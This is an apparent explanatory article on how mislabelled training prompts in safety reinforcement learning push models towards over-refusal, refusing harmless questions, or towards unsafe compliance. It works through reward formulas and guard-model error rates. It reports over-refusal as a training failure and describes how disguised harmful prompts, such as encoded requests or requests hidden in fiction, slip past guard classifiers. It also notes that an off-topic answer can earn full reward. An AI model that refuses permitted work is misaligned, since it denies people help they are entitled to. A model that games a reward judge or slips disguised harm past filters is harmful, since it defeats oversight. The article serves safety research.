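# How Prompt-Classifier Errors in Safety Training Cause Over-Refusal and Unsafe Compliance

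## How does a prompt's label decide what a model is rewarded for?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. This training can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it could have answered safely, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It can also lead to unsafe compliance, where a model gives harmful help. Either fault can have several causes, including errors in how prompts are sorted. Many training recipes sort prompts into harmful and harmless groups beforehand, then score the answers in each group by different standards. If a prompt is put in the wrong group, training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

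A prompt label is the category attached to a training prompt, and a prompt classifier is the model or rule that assigns it. A prompt is misrouted when a wrong label causes its answers to be judged by the wrong standard.

### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The policy samples several answers to a prompt, and a reward function (often another language model) scores each one. Training then updates the policy's weights to make higher-scored answers more likely and lower-scored answers less likely. The policy has no correct answer to copy and learns only from the scores. A different reward function therefore changes what it learns, even when the prompt and the sampled answers stay the same.

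Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced as a variant of an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO grades on a curve. For a group of G answers to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus its group's average score μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

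Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the question about the Python process, and six explain the command while two refuse. A reward for helpfulness might give each explanation 0.8 and each refusal 0.2. The average is 0.65, and the normalized advantages are about +0.6 for an explanation and −1.7 for a refusal. If the reward instead gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to anything else, a refusal gets about +1.7 and an explanation −0.6, so the same eight answers now train the policy to refuse rather than explain.

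If all eight answers score the same, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. But when the scores differ only slightly, the advantages get larger because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the group's standard deviation is small. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores less, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether its score was 0.9 or 0.1. GRPO therefore gives a slight markdown by a judge as much weight as a severe one.

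### A reward with two branches

A routed reward picks the scoring function by the label. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, it has this form:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y), & \text{if the label of } x \text{ is harmful} \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y), & \text{if the label of } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Papers usually write the condition as "if x is a harmful prompt". In practice the condition can only test the label.

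Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, give a complete example. Their recipe, TARS, starts from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, teaches it to reason before it answers, and then runs GRPO with eight answers per prompt on 2,000 prompts. For a prompt in the harmful group, the reward comes from the Moderation API, an OpenAI service that rates a text from 0 to 1 on topics such as harassment, hate and violence, with higher meaning more harmful. The highest of these ratings, written m(y) for an answer y, sets the score:

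$$r_{\text{safety}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(y) < 0.1 \\ 1 - m(y) & \text{if } m(y) \ge 0.1 \end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues added the 0.1 cut-off to give the policy more room to explore. An answer with a top rating of 0.09 gets the full reward, and one at 0.10 gets 0.9. For a prompt in the harmless group, the reward comes from GRM, a general preference model that scores task success and non-refusal. A sigmoid function maps its output to between 0 and 1. In both groups, the reward is zero if the model breaks the required reasoning format.

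The two branches also take different inputs. GRM scores the answer together with the prompt, whereas the moderation rating depends only on the answer. On the harmful branch, a polite refusal, a safe alternative, an irrelevant remark and a blank answer therefore all get the maximum score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a request for a Molotov cocktail recipe, to which a policy could reply "Cocktails are sweet" and still get that score.

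Kim and colleagues split the reward because of that weakness. Their early runs used only harmful prompts and only the safety reward. The reward soon reached its ceiling, answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous prompts as well. They tried two repairs. One kept the harmful prompts but scored them with GRM instead of the moderation rating. The other added harmless prompts, scored by GRM, and kept the moderation rating for the harmful ones. They preferred this second repair, the split, but their ablation (a comparison that changes one design choice at a time) supports it only modestly. When they plotted resistance to attacks against willingness to answer harmless questions, the two repairs lay on nearly the same curve. With the split, they could move further along the curve towards safety by changing the share of harmful prompts, but this made the model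 less helpful.

A second ablation tested borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful because of their words or topic. These prompts came from OR-Bench and made up half of the pool of harmless prompts. Adding them and scoring them with GRM reduced refusals while safety held steady. If a classifier had labelled the same prompts harmful, the moderation rating would have scored them instead, and that rating does not favour an answer over an apology.

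*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a similar problem when the only reward is a safety judge's probability. All 15 saved versions of a Llama model trained this way lost to the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. Adding a helpfulness term to the reward for benign and general prompts raised the win rate to 0.594 and 0.532 in the two Llama runs, though a Qwen model stayed below its starting point. Here too, the label decides which prompts get the helpfulness term.

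### Rules that depend on the label

OpenAI researchers had tied rewards to labels before TARS. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used three labels, one for each type of response they wanted. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot comply. A soft refusal, meant for conversations about self-harm, declines too but acknowledges the user's emotional state. "Comply" means full help. A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability that each of a list of simple statements holds for an answer: that it contains an apology, that it is judgmental, that it complies. The label selects the list and the ranking of answers that goes with it. Under "hard refusal" an answer that complies ranks lowest, and under "comply" an answer that refuses does. The resulting score joins a helpfulness score that every prompt receives:

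$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here p is the prompt, c is the answer, R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ are the grader's estimates, and wᵢ are their weights. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used rule-based rewards since GPT-4 launched.

Adding a rule score to the helpfulness score, instead of using the label to switch between scores, lets a helpful answer to a mislabelled prompt keep its helpfulness score, but the way the weights are fitted removes much of this protection. Mu and colleagues chose the weights so that the total reproduces the ranking that goes with the label, with a penalty wherever the better answer leads by less than one point. On hard-refusal prompts, the helpfulness model alone did not separate a perfect refusal from a clumsy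 one or from disallowed content, so all of the separation came from the rule score. By the same arithmetic, a harmless prompt labelled "hard refusal" would push the policy towards an apology unless the helpfulness model favoured a real answer by a wide margin, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

### Routed rewards in 2026

Piecewise rewards remain in current use. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, published one in September. Their method, SARA, trains models that write out their reasoning before the final answer, and it scores both parts:

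$$R = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 R^{\text{cot}} R^{\text{SA}} + \tfrac12 R^{\text{ans}}, & \text{harmful prompt} \\ 1 - \tfrac{\text{refusal score}}{10}, & \text{benign prompt} \end{cases}$$

A safety model rates the reasoning (R^cot) and the answer (R^ans). R^SA depends on how early the reasoning recognises harmful intent and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting, and ranges from 1 if the first sentence does so to 0 if no sentence does. For prompts labelled benign, another judge grades refusal from 0 to 10. As in TARS, GRPO's group formula turns these scores into advantages.

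The results are encouraging when the labels are correct. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the helpfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 67.6 to 91.2, while a 14-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 97.8 to 96.8. But a wrong label would do more harm here than in TARS. If a harmless prompt is in the harmful group, reasoning that correctly finds nothing wrong has an R^SA of zero and can earn at most half the reward. Reasoning that opens with a suspicion could earn the full reward if the judge credits unfounded suspicions.

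Other 2026 recipes also treat prompts differently depending on their label. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adapts the TARS data, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and a separate reward for each type. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), the label determines both the reward and whether a penalty applies. The penalty, used only on benign prompts, keeps the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. A harmless prompt labelled harmful would lose that protection and its helpfulness reward. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) separates "safety" prompts, whose answers a judge scores for safety and helpfulness together, from general prompts, whose answers get no safety score.

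### Harm judges and refusal judges

The safety branch of a routed reward can use either a harm judge or a refusal judge. A harm judge scores whether the answer contains harmful content, so a refusal and a harmless answer both score well. The moderation rating in TARS is a harm judge. A refusal judge gives refusals a high score and lowers the score of any answer that complies. On a harmful prompt, it is seldom clear which judge is in use, because a plain refusal scores well with either.

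*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple refusal judge, V_r, which returns 1 if the final answer matches a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The reward includes +r_a·V_r for a harmful prompt and −r_a·V_r for a benign one, where r_a is a fixed weight, so the label determines whether refusal raises or lowers the reward. For benign prompts, the reward also includes a bonus for non-refusing answers of above-average helpfulness, which a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful would lose. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a language model instead of the phrase list, but its judge likewise rewards refusal and penalises compliance on harmful data, and grades helpfulness on benign data.

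Some rewards fall between the two kinds. SARA's answer score measures harm, but its R^SA term requires the reasoning to recognise harmful intent. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, the safety reward is one minus the average of the Moderation API and StrongREJECT scores. Kim and colleagues use StrongREJECT to detect refusals, so this reward probably mixes a harm judge with a refusal judge.

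### Where the labels come from

A separate model can label the prompts. Mu and colleagues automatically gathered 6,700 safety-related conversations and labelled them with a moderation model, whose labels matched human labels on most prompts but not all.

More often, a prompt's label depends on which dataset it comes from. SARA treats 1,000 prompts from SafeChain as harmful and 1,000 from FalseReject, a dataset built to provoke over-refusal, as benign. Kim and colleagues likewise treat requests from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, as harmless, after making sure that it contained no explicitly harmful ones. These labels can be assigned without reading each prompt, so they can be wrong for prompts that are atypical of their dataset.

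A prompt's label can also be based on its seed, the earlier prompt from which it was written. The harmful data in *AlphaAlign* include about 30,000 prompts made by linguistic and contextual manipulation, which are labeled harmful like their seeds. OR-Bench used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into ones that only sound toxic, then filtered the results, so TARS labels them harmless. These labels can be wrong if the rewriting doesn't work as intended. Manipulating a harmful seed may remove the harm, leaving a harmless prompt labeled harmful, while rewriting and filtering may fail to remove it, leaving a harmful prompt labeled harmless.

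A harmless prompt labelled harmful is a false positive, and a harmful prompt labelled harmless is a false negative. With a two-branch reward, each prompt falls into one of four cases:

| Prompt | Label | Reward applied | Answers that score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful (right) | Safety reward | Refusals; with a harm judge, also safe alternatives |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | Helpfulness reward | Full, useful answers; refusals score low |
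| Harmless | Harmful (false positive) | Safety reward | With a refusal judge, only refusals; with a harm judge, refusals and useful answers alike |
| Harmful | Harmless (false negative) | Helpfulness reward | Answers that best fulfil the request, harmful detail included; refusals score low |

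## How often is the label wrong, and on which prompts?

A wrong label misroutes a prompt only if the prompt gets into the training pool. Mu and colleagues published figures that show roughly how often this happened in their pipeline, because they had two sets of labels for the same 6,751 prompts. The runs with rule-based rewards used only labels from a moderation model. A baseline model that learned from human ratings used labels from human annotators, who knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months.

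| Automatic label | Prompts with this label | Humans agreed | Disagreements (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3,230 | 85% | 485 |
| Hard refusal | 2,959 | 90% | 300 |
| Soft refusal | 562 | 96% | 20 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded agreement rates, assuming they cover both the training and the test prompts. Overall, the two sets of labels differ on about 800 prompts, or 12%.

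The annotators labeled 2,995 prompts "comply", but the moderation model labeled about 250 of these (8%) "refuse". Of the 3,756 prompts the annotators labeled "refuse", the model labeled about 485 (13%) "comply". By the annotators' standard, the model made almost twice as many false negatives as false positives.

Human labels can also be wrong. Under OpenAI's example policy, a model should comply with a request for a story whose main character commits suicide, but gently decline when users say they want to end their own life. It should classify hateful text on request but refuse to write it. Annotators therefore have to distinguish text about harm from requests for harm, and careful annotators can disagree. Mu and colleagues report the rate of agreement but no third reading to settle the disputed prompts. Some of the 800 disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, and on some prompts both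 labels may be wrong in the same way.

Their results also don't show how the disputed labels affected the model, because the model trained on human labels had a different reward as well.

### Guard models as prompt classifiers

Developers can sort prompts with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the harmful ones from S-Eval, a safety test set that also wraps its requests in ten kinds of attack. Three large language models set the reference label for each prompt by majority vote, so a guard model's score measures its agreement with that vote.

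Wu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). The 18 models averaged 75.75% on prompts, ranging from 39.91% for the first LlamaGuard to 91.17% for PolyGuard-8B. Newer models did not always score higher. LlamaGuard-4, from 2025, reached 66.52%, while WildGuard, from 2024, reached 86.37%.

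Even the best-scoring of these classifiers, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. These rates are roughly similar to the 13% and 8% at OpenAI, though the test sets differ.

Other guard models lean heavily toward one type of error. ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-positive than false-negative rates, while LlamaGuard-3-8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard had higher false-negative rates. In a training pipeline, sorting prompts with ShieldGemma would therefore send many harmless prompts to the safety reward, whereas sorting with WildGuard would send more harmful prompts to the helpfulness reward.

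Some classifiers now do well on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, which used to be a common source of errors. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces Arbiter, a guard model that writes a short case for reading a prompt as safe and another for reading it as unsafe, then compares them and picks a label. On XSTest, a test set with many of these alarming but harmless prompts, Arbiter flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts (12 of 250) and missed 3% of the harmful ones, while LlamaGuard-4 missed 22.5% of the harmful ones.

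Arbiter takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a classifier that gives its label directly. That is a serious delay for a filter in front of a live chatbot, but it matters much less for training data, which a developer has to label only once. At that speed, a single GPU would label 100,000 prompts in about 18 hours.

### Where the errors fall

Classifiers can do far worse than their average on disguised-harm prompts, which are harmful requests worded or framed to look harmless. On TRACE's encoded requests, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score fell from 91.17% to 4.60%. WildGuard, Octopus and the first LlamaGuard scored zero, meaning they caught none of the harmful prompts. The best score was 55%, from LlamaGuard-3-8B. Encoding is an extreme disguise, and a developer could decode such prompts before classifying them. Decoding doesn't help when a request is hidden inside a story. Wu and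 colleagues describe a piece of crude, sexually suggestive comic fiction that GPTSafeGuard passed as harmless humour, though their reference labels mark it as unsafe.

A classifier that catches most disguised harmful prompts can also flag many harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, a dataset for studying jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), the guard model AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful prompts but flagged 31% of the harmless ones. Arbiter caught about the same share of the harmful prompts and flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. A developer who compared only recall would rate the two about equally, but AprielGuard would send about four times as many harmless prompts to the safety reward.

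A classifier can also change a prompt's label when the prompt's form changes but its meaning doesn't. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that five of nine small guard models relabelled at least one malicious prompt as benign after such a change. These models are built to filter live services, so the finding matters for safety training only if a developer uses a similar model to sort prompts.

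Arbiter's false-positive rate is lower on XSTest, which includes safe prompts with alarming words such as "kill", than on WildGuardMix (6.18%), the dataset that supplied its training prompts. At least for this model, such words no longer seem to be the main cause of false positives. The harder borderline prompts are probably those that touch on a regulated or sensitive subject without any alarming word. GPTSafeGuard, for example, flagged a harmless question about investment products because it classed a general overview as unqualified financial advice.

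*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), which presents a faster successor to Arbiter, lists implicit intent, indirect requests and subtle context as the things that make a prompt hard to classify. In its comparison, OpenAI's Moderation API scored an F1 of 12.1% on the prompts in WildGuardMix, where the best guard models reach about 89%. A likely reason is that a moderation service rates what a text contains, and a politely worded request for dangerous instructions may contain nothing offensive.

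### How a low error rate fills the harmful group

The effect of an error rate of a few per cent depends on what share of the prompts are harmful. Suppose a developer sorts 100,000 prompts, of which 2% are harmful, with a classifier that has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The classifier flags 1,900 of the 2,000 harmful prompts and 1,960 of the 98,000 harmless ones. The safety judge then receives 3,860 prompts, just over half of which are harmless.

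With π for the share of harmful prompts, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the harmless share of the flagged prompts is:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,r + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

When harmful prompts are rare, (1 − π) is close to one, so the false-positive rate f applies to nearly all prompts and even a small f produces many false positives.

A 2% false-positive rate is close to the best Arbiter achieved. When trained and tested on ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, it flagged 2.27% of harmless prompts and missed 9.67% of harmful ones. The table below applies measured rates to the same 100,000 prompts.

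| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless share of flagged prompts | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (95% recall, 2% false positives) | 1,900 | 1,960 | 51% | 100 |
| Arbiter, rates on ToxicChat | 1,807 | 2,225 | 55% | 193 |
| PolyGuard-8B, rates on TRACE | 1,808 | 8,928 | 83% | 192 |

These rates would change with a different mix of prompts, so the table shows the size of the effect but cannot predict the result for any particular pipeline.

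The two errors also affect their groups to very different degrees. In the worked example, about half the prompts labeled harmful are actually harmless. Only about one in a thousand prompts labeled harmless is actually harmful, because the 100 missed harmful prompts join 96,040 harmless ones. Balancing the groups afterwards doesn't change these proportions. A developer who draws 1,000 prompts from each group would get about 500 mislabeled prompts from the harmful group and perhaps one from the harmless group. That one prompt could still matter if it belongs to a kind of request that the classifier regularly misses.

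A human evaluation by Mu and colleagues probably shows the same effect in real conversations. They filtered WildChat with their moderation model, added 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, and asked researchers on the team to decide how a model should respond to each. The researchers marked 283 prompts "comply" and 70 "hard refusal". At least 85 of the "comply" prompts came from WildChat, since only 198 prompts came from XSTest. If the filter kept the prompts that the moderation model considered unsafe, as it did in the paper's other WildChat test, then a model should answer more than half of the flagged WildChat prompts, excluding any that called for a soft refusal.

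The effect nearly vanishes when half the prompts are harmful before sorting. With the same 95% recall and 2% false-positive rate, only about 2% of the flagged prompts would then be harmless. The problem arises when the classifier sorts ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Recipes that take equal numbers of prompts from a harmful and a harmless dataset avoid it, but they depend on those datasets being labeled correctly.

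### Labels that no classifier assigned

Datasets label harm differently because their makers have different ideas of it. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of Arbiter, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
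|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6.2% of the harmless prompts in that dataset but 38.5% of those in AEGIS2.0. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 9.7% of the harmful prompts in its own dataset but 36.3% of those in WildGuardMix. Some of this gap arises because a classifier does worse on unfamiliar topics and styles, and some probably arises because a prompt labeled harmful in one dataset may be labeled harmless in another. These figures aren't enough to tell how much each cause contributes.

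The difference matters for any recipe that draws its harmful prompts from one dataset and its harmless prompts from another. If the makers of the first dataset labeled borderline requests harmful and the makers of the second labeled them harmless, similar requests would have opposite labels, and the policy would get opposite rewards for the same kind of answer. Reading the prompts might not reveal this, because each label could be correct by its own dataset's rules.

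Labels inherited from a seed prompt are at greater risk of being wrong when the model that rewrites the seed is learning from a reward. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker that rewrites prompts and a defender that answers them. The seeds are 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. An attack succeeds if the defender answers a rewritten harmful seed unsafely or refuses a rewritten harmless one, so the seed's label determines what counts as success.

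The defender's reward has two parts. The defender gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether a guard model, Qwen3Guard, judges its answer safe. A refusal term also rewards refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, and penalises the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus bonuses for correct formatting and for trying varied strategies. None of these terms measures whether the rewritten prompt still makes the same request as its seed.

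Suppose the refusal term uses the seed's label and each part of the defender's reward is worth one point. If the attacker faithfully rewrites a harmful seed and the defender refuses, the defender gets +2 and the attacker gets −2. If the rewritten request is no longer harmful and the defender gives a harmless answer, the defender gains a point for a safe answer but loses one for not refusing, so both models get zero before the attacker's bonuses. Compared with the first case, the attacker scores two points more because its rewrite removed the harm, and the defender scores two points less despite answering correctly.

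The reverse drift, in which a harmless seed turns into a harmful request, is worse for safety because the reward gives the defender no reason to refuse. Refusing gains a point for a safe answer and loses one for refusing a prompt labelled safe, while giving harmful help loses a point for an unsafe answer and gains one for complying. Both total zero.

A faithful attack that succeeds still earns the attacker +2, more than any drifted one. Drift therefore helps the attacker mainly once the defender has learned to resist faithful attacks. The attacker also starts by imitating Gemini-2.5-Pro's rewrites, which may keep it closer to the seed's meaning. All of this is inferred from the reward formula and holds only if rewritten prompts keep their seeds' labels. To test it, people who have not seen the seeds would need to relabel a sample of rewritten prompts from late in training.

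### Prompts for which neither label is right

The harm from answering a dual-use prompt depends on how detailed the answer is, or on an intent that the prompt does not show. Better classifiers and more careful annotators cannot settle the label, because the prompt lacks the information needed.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model given refusal-based safety training. Both ask for the same technical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with usable figures. The other opens by asking how to do it, and o3 refused outright after reasoning that the request concerned explosives and that its policy did not allow such instructions.

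Yuan and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it gives no error rate. It also shows how a trained model behaves, not a prompt classifier. But a classifier that sorts prompts by apparent intent has the same problem. The label "harmful" would train the policy to refuse a licensed fireworks technician, while "harmless" would reward the most complete answer, whoever asked. If the two wordings got different labels, the policy would learn to refuse or comply based on phrasing.

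OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required a model to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues describe a revised policy that depends on how much the answer would help someone do harm. For instance, a model may answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques but no operational detail. Under this policy, a correct decision requires reading the answer as well as the prompt.

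Adding a third label, "dual-use", only partly helps. In an evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, a reasoning model sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious based on the prompt alone. They concede that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier leans conservative, labeling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. Their example is a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common type of software flaw, which could come from a student, a security tester or an intruder. Such prompts are not rare in safety-related traffic. More than half of the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts in the evaluation concerned illicit wrongdoing, the topic that contains most of the dual-use cases.

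## What does a model learn from a harmless request scored by a safety judge?

Suppose a classifier labels a harmless question, such as "Is it safe to drink alcohol while taking sleeping pills?", as harmful. The policy samples eight answers, and a safety judge scores them in place of the helpfulness reward. What the policy learns depends mostly on the kind of judge and on whether any of the eight answers is a refusal.

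### A refusal judge reverses the lesson

With a refusal judge, such as the phrase list in *AlphaAlign*, the sleeping-pill question has the same outcome as the question about the Python process. If two of the eight answers refuse and six explain the risk, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each explanation gets −0.58, the reverse of what a helpfulness reward would teach. Careful and careless explanations get the same penalty.

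This push towards refusal needs at least one refusal in the group. If all eight answers explain the risk, all eight score 0 and the policy learns nothing. But a language model that judges refusals can give partial credit. It might then score the most hedged explanation highest, which could push the policy towards refusal before the policy has ever refused.

### A harm judge can leave refusals and answers tied

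TARS bases its moderation rating on the answer alone, and any answer rated below 0.1 gets the full reward of 1. One of the harmless prompts that Kim and colleagues used asks which items from local markets make good souvenirs. If a classifier had labelled this prompt harmful, a list of souvenirs and an apology would both have scored 1. When all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, they produce no update.

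A wrong label on a plainly harmless prompt still hurts training by removing the correction a helpfulness reward would provide. That reward would have favoured the better lists and marked down any refusals among the eight responses. Without it, a policy that already refuses the souvenir question now and then would keep doing so.

The tie depends on the 0.1 cut-off. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes SEAR, a successor to TARS. SEAR's safety reward is simply one minus the highest moderation rating, so a refusal rated 0.001 gets a higher safety reward than a list of souvenirs rated 0.02. In the first version of SEAR, this gap would rarely determine which response gets the higher total reward, because the reward for a harmful prompt also includes a bonus of up to 0.3 for harmful content in the reasoning. The bonus is meant to make the model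 think through the unsafe reading of a request before it gives a safe answer. On a harmless prompt misclassified as harmful, it would favour reasoning that invents a harmful reading.

Unlike the question about souvenirs, the question about sleeping pills can't be answered usefully without mentioning overdose, and a moderation model may rate that as mildly harmful. Suppose it rates each of the six explanations 0.3, for a reward of 0.7, while the two refusals get a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.775, so each refusal is 0.225 above it and each explanation is 0.075 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.13, gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with the refusal judge.

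### Why the size of the gap drops out

Let p be the share of refusals in the group and m the moderation rating of every useful answer. A refusal earns 1 and a useful answer earns 1 − m, so the average is 1 − (1 − p)m. A refusal lies (1 − p)m above the average, a useful answer lies pm below it, and the standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)). Dividing gives:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{refusal}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{answer}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

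The rating m cancels, so explanations rated 0.1 get the same negative advantage as explanations rated 0.9. Only the number of refusals in the group matters. A lone refusal among eight answers gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, which *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves is the largest possible in a group of eight. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with a divisor of seven instead of eight, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivation. The two advantages in the example then become +1.62 and −0.54, and m still cancels.

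Dividing by the spread matters much less when the judge gives only 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calculates that the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 for groups of eight with such rewards. It can vary far more with fractional rewards. In TARS, the gap between a refusal and a marked-down answer can range from 0.1 to 1, so the division can strengthen a slight preference tenfold, although the preference disappears below the cut-off.

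Some variants of GRPO omit this step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the difference between the three algorithms to how they treat the standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO does not divide by it. With Dr. GRPO, the refusals in the example would keep an advantage of +0.225, and if the explanations had been rated 0.1, the refusals would get only +0.075. Training would still push the model towards refusal, but in proportion to the judge's rating of the explanations.

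Dividing by the spread also enlarges random differences between scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise and shows that when the true differences are small, the division mostly magnifies the noise. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results with a dense, noisy reward model and changed little where the reward was sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that the smaller the variance of a prompt's rewards, the larger the minimum error in the update computed from them.

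When a harmless prompt is misrouted to a safety judge, none of its answers does any harm, so much of the difference between their ratings probably comes from the words they happen to contain. A short apology contains almost nothing a moderation model could flag, while an explanation of overdose risk will sometimes cross the cut-off. This noise in the ratings should therefore favour refusals on average instead of cancelling out over many groups. This inference is based on how the scores work and assumes that refusals do not repeat the alarming details of the request.

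### Groups with more than two scores

In real groups, answers to the same question get different ratings. Suppose three of the six explanations are cautious enough to stay under the cut-off and the other three are rated 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The two refusals and the three cautious explanations then each get +0.73, and the others get −0.62, −1.06 and −1.96. The policy learns to avoid the most explicit explanation, which it can do by refusing or by answering more vaguely. Training with a harm judge would then produce vaguer answers as well as more refusals, and a count of refusals would miss the loss of detail.

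An unrelated failure in the group can also keep most of the explanations from being penalized. If one of the six explanations rated 0.3 breaks the reasoning format that TARS requires, and so scores zero, it gets −2.38, the refusals get +1.08 and the other five explanations get +0.04. Those five are then just above the average, though still well below the refusals. Such failures probably become rarer as the policy learns the format, so this effect would fade during training.

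Giving full strength to small gaps also doesn't always derail training. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a run with averaged, fractional rewards and no control on length diverged after about 850 steps, while a run on another model with length control trained normally. The paper describes the amplification as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

### The policy has to refuse before it can learn to refuse

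GRPO can only reinforce a refusal that the policy has sampled. If the policy refuses a prompt with probability q, the probability that a group of eight samples contains at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. This is about 15% at q = 2% and about 94% at q = 30%. The table combines these probabilities with the advantages from the formula, assuming the judge gives every refusal the same score and every useful answer the same lower score.

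| Refusals among the eight | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each useful answer | Share of groups if the policy refuses 2% of the time | Share of groups if it refuses 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | under 0.1% | 25.4% |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | under 0.1% | 13.6% |
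| 5 to 7 | +0.77 to +0.38 | −1.29 to −2.65 | under 0.1% | 5.8% |

A refusal gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, but it is then only one answer out of eight. If each policy is treated as a simple choice between refusing and answering, the average push on the log-odds of refusing is about eight times as strong for the policy that refuses 30% of the time as for the one that refuses 2% of the time. Each increase in the refusal rate also strengthens the push by putting refusals into more groups, until the policy refuses about half the time.

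A wrong label may therefore do no harm on a prompt that the policy almost always answers. TARS trains on each prompt three times, so a misrouted prompt produces only 24 responses in the whole run. If the policy refuses it 2% of the time, there is a 62% chance that none of the 24 is a refusal. Wrong labels do most of their damage on requests that the policy already refuses fairly often, which are likely to include borderline prompts that are also hard to classify.

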